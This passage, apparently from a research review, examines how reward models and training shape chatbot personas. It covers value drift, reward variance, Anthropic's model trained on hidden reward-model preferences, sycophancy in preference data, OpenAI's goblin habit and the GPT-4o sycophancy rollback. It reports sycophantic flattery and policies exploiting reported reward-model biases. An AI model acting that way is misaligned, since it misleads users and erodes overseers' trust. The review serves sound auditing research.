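In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from pretrained-only models, which let them compare the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Throughout training, they repeatedly asked the models the same 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated how likely each response was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

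Fine-tuning quickly shifted the models toward the most common stance in the training examples. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and this probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca instead raised its average probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and that of a neutral answer by only 1.

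The researchers then trained the policies on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and report "minimal to no value drift". But in their own results for PPO on UltraFeedback, support rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. The rise on climate change is larger than the shift in support on immigration that they attribute to fine-tuning on Alpaca.

Another experiment, one of the cleaner tests of a reward model's influence, reversed the preferences in the training data. The researchers used a language model to write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. The supporting response was always the chosen one in the first version of the data, and the opposing response was always chosen in the second. Under PPO, support for immigration changed by 0 points with the first version and fell by 2 with the second, so opposite preferences produced nearly the same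 model. DPO raised support by 53 points with the first version, so the data contained a usable signal.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the PPO result to the KL penalty, and they found larger shifts with a smaller β. But a poorly trained reward model would have the same effect, and so would a policy that rarely took a clear side, because PPO would have few examples to reinforce. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by using the reward model to score the policy's own supporting and opposing responses.

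However, fine-tuning does not appear to settle a policy's manner. In the preference data studied, the two responses in a typical pair take similar stances and differ mainly in verbosity, tone and writing style. Ordinary preference data therefore gives a reward model little information about which stance to take on immigration, but a good deal about how to talk. This fits the training experiments on length, in which the choice of reward model changed the policy's answers considerably.

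To separate the effect of the starting policy from that of the reward model, an auditor needs the policy from just before preference training. If that policy is already warm, perhaps because of a leaning in the base model that the reward model also inherited, the reward model can explain only the later change. Training two different starting policies against one reward model, and one starting policy against two reward models, would show whether the starting policy or the reward model affects the persona more.

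### Mismatch between reward model and policy

A reward model that judges responses well can still fail to improve a policy. In best-of-N tests by Malik and colleagues, reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models selected, averaged over seven tests. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned policy from the Allen Institute for AI.

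The benchmark was a poor guide to the team's PPO runs, in which most of the decent reward models raised the same policy from an average of 54.1 on nine tests to about 60, the level of a version trained with DPO on comparable data. The exceptions were reward models that did not match the policy in one of two ways:

- **Base model:** Some came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Both descend from the same pretrained Llama, so a difference in later training was enough to cause trouble.
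- **Prompts:** Some had learned only from Skywork's preference data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data.

Policies trained against these reward models did much worse, and some hardly improved. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap for the reward models with a different base. These reward models could pick good answers from the starting policy, so their failure probably has to do with how training uses the scores or with the new responses the policy writes as it changes.

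Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Auditors who choose reward models from a leaderboard may therefore be studying ones that would do little to improve the policy they care about.

#### Too little spread in the rewards

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an accurate reward model can fail by giving the policy's responses scores that are too close together. They measure this by the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for that prompt. Because it is calculated over responses the policy writes, it depends on both the policy and the reward model.

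The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

$$\frac{C}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\,r(x,y)\,]\big)^{1/3}}$$

where *C* depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and the policy's network. The bound holds for any reward that one might want to raise, including the true one.

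Suppose a reward model scores rude answers −5 and all others 1. For a policy that is rude half the time, the variance of the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6², or 9. For a policy that is rude once in a thousand responses, it is about 0.036, or 250 times smaller, so the minimum training time is about 6.3 times longer if *C* is the same. The same reward model can therefore train one policy much more slowly than another.

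Low reward variance also limits how fast a persona can change. The covariance between a trait and the reward cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, and a trait that is either present or absent has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. For the mostly polite policy, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.19. By the covariance rule, the share of responses with any such trait can therefore initially change by at most about 9.5 percentage points per unit of 1/β.

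Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong. The proofs assume exact calculations over all possible responses, whereas real training uses samples. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training was still faster when the reward scores varied more, as the theory predicts. Some policies improved more with an imperfect reward model than with the true reward, because the imperfect model spread its scores more widely.

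Nobody has tested whether low variance explains the failed PPO runs at the Allen Institute. Both studies also measured quality. A policy that gains no skill from a reward model could still learn its preference for long answers, if the differences in score come from length.

This mismatch is the easiest of the five problems to detect because an auditor doesn't have to train anything. The auditor can sample a few dozen responses to each of many prompts, score them, and calculate the variance. To compare reward models with different scales, the auditor should first divide each one's scores by their overall spread. Comparing the two models' base models and training prompts would reveal the differences that Malik and colleagues found harmful.

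### Learning about reward models from text

A policy can also match a reward model's preferences because it was trained on text describing them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using 52 invented preferences. These included higher scores for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense, and lower scores for advice to see a doctor.

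The researchers continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, memos and chat logs that described these preferences as real findings. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to act on 47 of them. They removed fine-tuning examples in which any of the other five could have applied, and the simulated reward did not depend on those five.

Training on the documents alone changed the policy's behavior very little. After further training that rewarded 47 of the preferences, the policy also acted much more often on the five held-out ones, such as ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. Two other ways of choosing the held-out five gave similar results. Without the documents, the rest of the training produced far less of the held-out behavior. Both steps therefore mattered, since the documents supplied the list of preferences and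 rewards for some of them led the policy to act on others.

Marks and colleagues also tested preferences that appeared only in the prompt. They gave the trained policy several news articles and asked about an unrelated article. One of the articles reported that reward models favor a particular habit, such as adding unnecessary code blocks. The policy adopted such habits more often when the article attributed the preference to reward models than when it named mathematicians or academic reviewers. General suggestibility is therefore an unlikely explanation.

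In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting policy. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. A classifier counted how many of the described preferences each response followed, and DPO trained the policy to favor responses with high counts over those with low counts. After training, the policy again followed the five held-out preferences more often.

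Two results may seem surprising. Supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring responses made the policy follow the held-out preferences less often than it had after training on the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples where the response could have followed a held-out preference but didn't, so the policy learned to ignore it. And when a new preference appeared only in the prompt, attributing it to reward models made little difference, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The evidence for this broader effect therefore comes mainly from the original experiment.

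In both studies, the researchers planted the documents and trained the policy to act on most of what the documents described, so the results show that this route is possible but not that it is common. But real pretraining text contains discussions of how reward models favor long or flattering answers. So if a chatbot shows those traits and an open reward model scores them highly, the match alone does not prove that the reward model's scores caused them.

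An auditor could look for traits that people have often attributed to reward models but that the one used in training does not favor. If the policy acquires these as well, it plausibly learned them from text. A stronger test would repeat the training with only the reward for one trait removed. If the policy still acquires that trait, the reward for it was not necessary. The auditor could also repeat the run from a policy that has never read about reward models' preferences, but that would require filtering the pretraining text, which few outsiders can afford to do. A cheaper option is to check for preferences that nobody had described when the policy's pretraining data was collected, such as one open reward model's preference for triple spaces on certain topics. If the policy acquires these, it is very unlikely to have learned them by reading.

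## Observations of released and deployed models

Most training experiments use small models and change one thing at a time, whereas companies that release chatbots change many things at once, usually in private. Observing the finished models can show whether the experimental patterns also occur at full scale, but it rarely isolates a cause. The best cases to study are those where anyone can download both the policy and the reward model that trained it.

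### Reward models released with their policies

Nvidia has released both a reward model and a language model trained on it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) built the reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They then trained another copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score higher on the reward model, which produced Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. Since Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is also public, outsiders can compare the model before and after this training.

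The team tried three training algorithms. Two of them, PPO and REINFORCE, used the reward model. REINFORCE is a simpler method without a critic, and here it compared each response with three others to the same prompt. The third, DPO, used the human preference pairs directly. The table gives the average length of responses on one benchmark and the win rate on another, which consists of difficult user requests:

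| Policy | Average length in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,729 | 55.7% |
| REINFORCE with the reward model | 2,200 | 85.0% |
| PPO with the reward model | 1,843 | 58.6% |
| DPO without it (three variants) | 1,497–1,515 | 52.6–52.9% |

REINFORCE raised the reward much further than PPO did and also lengthened the answers more, as would be expected if the reward model scores longer answers higher. But better answers may also need more words, and the REINFORCE policy improved from 38.1% to 57.6% on a third benchmark, which adjusts for length. The shorter answers under DPO suggest that the human choices alone did not favor length. That comparison is confounded too, because the reward model also learned from separate helpfulness ratings, and DPO learned from responses that other models had written.

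The evidence on warmth is a single example. When the researchers asked how many r's "strawberry" contains, the REINFORCE policy began with "A sweet question!" and counted the letters correctly. The PPO and DPO policies simply answered two.

The annotators also explained their choices in writing, and a language model classified 6,618 of these explanations. About 20% mentioned conciseness, 1.4% friendliness, 0.5% empathy, and 1.4% agreement with the user or a match with the user's style. These figures suggest that the preference data put little pressure on the policy to become warm or flattering.

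However, people's stated reasons are an incomplete guide to what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said which qualities they valued in a chatbot and then rated 29,347 responses. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or the language of refusals, but these predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities it had asked about. Specific complaints were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings.

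#### Other pairs

Nvidia used the same reward model for LN-Super, a 49-billion-parameter model. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), the developers trained this policy to maximize the reward model's score on prompts from the same collection. Nvidia has therefore trained two public policies with one public reward model. The link is less direct between Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, an earlier and larger policy, and its reward model. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes using that reward model to rank and filter responses for training, so its scores influenced the policy through the choice of training examples.

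InternLM2 and Starling each have a published reward model and policy, but the reward model may not be the version that trained the policy, so these pairs need checking first. The InternLM2 team, for instance, revised its reward model over three rounds. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a poor candidate because its preference stage used DPO.

#### The missing comparison

Nvidia's researchers measured length and quality, but not hedging, flattery, warmth or moral commentary. A study that compares the 70-billion-parameter pair on these traits still seems to be missing. It would not require any training:

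1. Sample 64 responses from the original Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to each of several hundred everyday prompts. Score them with Nvidia's reward model and label them for each trait.
2. Calculate the covariance between each trait and the reward within each prompt, and record whether the trait should rise or fall.
3. Measure the traits in the trained policy's responses to the same prompts.
4. Repeat the first two steps with reward models that had no part in training this policy.

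The last step is a control, which tests whether a Skywork reward model predicts the changes just as well. If it does, the match shows only that reward models tend to favor the same things. The study would also need more than five traits, since random guessing would get all five directions right one time in 32, or more often if the traits tend to change together.

Nvidia's reward model and policy share a base model, Llama, so they may resemble each other for that reason alone. Measuring how the policy's manner changed from the original Llama's, rather than the manner itself, removes most of this problem. A subtler problem remains because a reward model may be biased toward its own base model's style. Fein and colleagues warn that this bias may inflate the scores of a policy built on the same base, whatever the quality of its answers. Training could then strengthen habits that Llama already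 had.

A causal test would repeat the training with an edited reward model, as the *BiasReducer* experiment did with smaller policies. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia report that the REINFORCE run took the equivalent of 64 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. Two such runs, one with the original reward model and one with the edited one, would take about 1,000 chip-hours, which is within the budgets of many university groups.

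### Which traits people choose

For most chatbots, outsiders can see neither the reward model nor the preference data. They can examine public preference data instead and ask whether the traits that people choose are also the ones that chatbots show. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a tool that does both. For each pair of responses, a language model decides which one shows more of a trait. The tool then compares these decisions with the human choices:

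$$\text{strength} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the two responses differ in the trait, *p*ₒ is how often people choose the response with more of the trait in those pairs, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, here 0.5. Suppose the responses differ in length in 80% of pairs, and people choose the longer one in 60% of those. The strength is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. This equals the share of all pairs in which people chose the longer response (48%) minus the share in which they chose the shorter one (32%).

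The researchers applied the tool to 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, the chatbot-comparison site later renamed LMArena and then Arena:

| Chosen more often | Strength | Chosen less often | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant in tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits more limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
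| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

The table includes some form of two of the five persona traits, verbosity and hedging. People tended to choose verbose and confident answers and to reject those that admitted uncertainty. The confidence result agrees with the audits in which reward models penalized hedging. However, the figures are correlations, and the traits overlap. For instance, an answer with more examples is usually longer, so the table may count one preference several times.

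Preferences also vary with the kind of labeler. In a second dataset, MultiPref, the strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert choices, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's choices. A developer who replaces experts with an AI judge to save money might therefore get a reward model that favors length more. PRISM contributors also favored verbose and confident answers, but preferred a more polite and less casual tone.

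#### Traits in the models

Findeis and colleagues then ran the same 500 prompts through successive versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compared each response with GPT-4o's. The families differed considerably in their use of bold and italics, but over about a year they came to compliment the user at similar rates. ChatGPT's personality changed most from version to version. All the models raised ethical considerations about equally often. This is one of the few measurements related to moral commentary in deployed models, but it can also count responses that discuss ethics because the user asked.

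These trends cannot show which reward model, if any, was responsible, because the study does not link any model to the data that trained it. The study comes closest when it compares two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one that Meta released to the public in April 2025 and an experimental one that competed on Chatbot Arena. The Arena version was more verbose with a strength of 0.97, which means it gave the longer answer to at least 97% of the prompts. It was also far more enthusiastic (0.95) and used more bold and italics (0.96).

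Training a model to win votes on Chatbot Arena could well produce these differences. Voters only modestly preferred longer responses, but training can turn a small, consistent preference into a near-universal habit, as the formula for ideal training predicts. Enthusiasm is harder to explain, since it was not among the five traits that voters favored most. Without an account of how Meta trained the two versions, the match is only suggestive, because different fine-tuning examples or a hidden instruction to be lively could have had the same effect.

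### Agreement in preference data

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to labelers who like being told they are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A language model graded responses from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation) and judged whether the claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

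| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap means the same thing as the strength figures above, so on Chatbot Arena the preference for agreement (8.6 points) is about half the preference for verbosity (16 points). This comparison is approximate because the two studies used different samples and graders.

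The averages also hide differences between kinds of claims. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable response had an advantage in all three datasets. When the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, its advantage was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The instructions may explain part of the variation. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote for whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values.

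Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that models learn flattery from human feedback. That is a fair description of the labels, but training can amplify a small preference in the labels into a large one in the policy. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If a reward model learned exactly this preference and scored nothing else, ideal training at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by more than 1,000. For Community Alignment, the factor would be about 7. Real training stops far short of these numbers, but the choice of dataset could still matter a great deal.

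The Meta researchers add that a reward model might learn to reward agreement from cases where the user was right and then also reward it where the user is wrong. They did not train a reward model on any of the three datasets, so this remains untested.

#### Rubrics that reward agreement

The same paper includes a training experiment with AI judges. From 3,602 values that chatbots express in real conversations, the researchers picked 20 for being likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, yet the rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views".

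They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against each of the 40 rubrics and measured how often the policy agreed when it should not have:

| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement with the emphasized values (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

At the end of training, the policy trained on the emphasized version of the rubric was more sycophantic in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9% compared with 36.9% for the other policy. Only the rubric differed within each pair, so this is good evidence that a rubric's wording can make a policy more sycophantic. The effect was small but still growing when training stopped. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions, so emphasizing a value does not increase sycophancy in general.

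### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit that traced a strange habit in deployed models back to a reward that may have caused it. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often, mostly in metaphors. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

Many of the mentions of goblins and gremlins were in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that adds hidden instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI's staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to check whether responses the model had written during reinforcement learning scored higher when they contained "goblin" or "gremlin" than other responses to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out for giving higher scores to responses with these words.

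The post mixes measurements with inferences, which the table separates:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions increased after GPT-5.1 | "Goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% | Measured |
| The Nerdy setting accounted for most mentions | 2.5% of responses contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin" | Measured |
| Creature words went with a higher Nerdy reward | True in 76.2% of the datasets audited | Measured, as an association |
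| The reward caused the increase under the Nerdy setting | Mentions rose during training with this reward | Inferred |
| The habit spread from there to ordinary conversations | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt | Inferred |
| Recycled outputs reinforced the habit | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Inferred |

The second row implies that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. By itself, this is weak evidence about rewards, because the hidden instructions asked for "playful use of language" and could have led to these mentions without any training.

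The comparison of rewards is stronger evidence because it uses the actual reward and responses to the same task. It shows that mentions of goblins were associated with higher reward, but it does not isolate their effect. Playful responses may have scored higher for their humor and also happened to mention goblins. Training would make goblins more common whether the word or the humor raised the score. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself mattered. OpenAI does not report such a test, the average size of the bonus, or the number of datasets.

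The post also doesn't specify whether the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model or from an AI judge with a rubric. The case therefore supports the claim that a reward can change a persona, but that reward may not have come from a learned reward model.

#### Spread to other conversations

Developers applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions also increased without that prompt. For a rare word, an equal proportional increase means training multiplied its odds by about the same factor with and without the prompt. The formula for ideal training leaves out this kind of spillover between prompts.

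OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. Another reward that favored whimsical wording could also have raised both rates together. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI does not mention doing this in its post.

Developers often fine-tune the next model on responses collected from an earlier one, so a habit that the earlier model learned from a reward can also spread through imitation. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. An auditor who had examined only the rewards used for GPT-5.5 might have missed where the habit came from.

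OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the retirement, but that shows only the effect of no longer using the Nerdy prompt. Because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, it would be unclear which change was responsible even if a model trained afterward never mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so they added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

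### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known persona change in a deployed chatbot happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that training combined several reward signals, each with its own weight, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the user ratings probably contributed, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

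A numerical example shows how this could happen without any change to the primary reward. Suppose it takes off 1.0 for flattery and the new signal adds 1.5:

| Weight on the primary reward | Weight on user ratings | Combined reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.75 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.25 |

An auditor who tested only the primary reward would find a penalty for flattery in all three cases, yet training would encourage flattery in the last one. An audit of a system with several rewards needs the weight given to each reward as well as the reward models. In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, a larger weight on user approval produced more hearts and a bubblier tone, which makes OpenAI's explanation more credible. So does the company's later work with ARGO, which found mild sycophancy in a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices.

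OpenAI gave this explanation after the fact and calls it an "early assessment." It also lists other possible causes, including fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It does not report rates of sycophancy before and after the update, or any test in which the model was retrained without the user ratings.

OpenAI's pre-release checks also included no test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. User approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, so a flaw that pleased users could go uncorrected at both stages.

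Before the rollback was complete, OpenAI reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both training and system prompts. The persona users saw therefore depended on the system prompt as well as on rewards.

### Other sources of the same traits

The two OpenAI cases concern rewards, but the same traits can appear at stages where no reward model is involved. Researchers can look for them stage by stage in public checkpoints. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions.

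They separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how much a user's claim moves it:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap before the suggestion} - \text{gap after it}$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose a policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 10%, a lead of 2.1 in natural log probability. If a user's opinion pushes it toward Sydney by 1.5, the policy keeps its answer. A base model that starts at 50% and 25%, a lead of 0.7, switches under the same push. Both models give the user's opinion equal weight, but a test that counts changed answers would classify only the base model as sycophantic. This matters in practice because post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's preferred answer by between 2 and 20.

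By this measure, deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. Every base model already moved toward the suggested answer, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable stranger's. Across ten such comparisons for each model and dataset, the direction was the same in the final model as in its base model in 196 of 200 cases.

The tendency to give in to an objection has a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base. The researchers could not test one base model this way. In Tülu 3, the tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo-2, also from the Allen Institute, it grew at every stage.

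The preference stage therefore cannot be the origin of this habit in Tülu 3, although it may have strengthened it in OLMo-2. Reward models may still have influenced the habit indirectly, since developers often fine-tune models on other chatbots' responses, and reward models may have shaped those chatbots. The study covers multiple-choice answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it does not show where flattery in longer replies comes from.

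#### Warmth without a reward model

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that sycophancy can increase without a reward for it. It is the version, published in *Nature*, of the 2025 warmth study mentioned earlier. The Oxford researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer tone without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses without using a reward model.

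On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Apart from one small model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the change.

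Several controls help to rule out other explanations:

- **The conversations:** The researchers rewrote the same responses in a cold style and fine-tuned three of the models on them. Error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', so the conversations alone do not explain the damage.
- **Length:** The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
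- **Fine-tuning itself:** Asking the original models to be warm in the system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The cold style was also more direct and concise, so the comparison does not fully isolate warmth. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and some had probably also been trained with reinforcement learning. An earlier reward model could therefore have created the connection between warmth and agreement that the new training exposed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the connection could also come from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to protect a relationship.

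If making a model warmer also makes it more likely to agree with users, a reward for warmth could produce sycophancy. A developer might then test the reward model for a preference for sycophancy, find none, and wrongly conclude that the reward model wasn't the cause. A developer could also wrongly blame a reward model that favors agreement when the policy's agreement actually comes from warm fine-tuning examples.

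#### Context and versions

Information about the user can also change a chatbot's manner without any training. In the last part of their study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The average increase with the user's profile is more than twice the effect of the rubrics in the training experiment, though the models differ and the profiles describe invented people.

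An outsider observing a deployed chatbot sees the combined effect of its training, hidden instructions and stored information about the user. Testing through a developer interface, with a fixed prompt and no memory, removes some of these influences, but the chatbot may behave differently for users in the app.

A developer can replace a model without changing its name. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September with a version that repeats itself less, but kept the same name in the developer interface. Anyone comparing responses from before and after the replacement could wrongly attribute the differences to changes in the prompts or users. They also found few comparable measurements of verbal habits and sycophancy for the newest models in their review of evidence up to October 2026.
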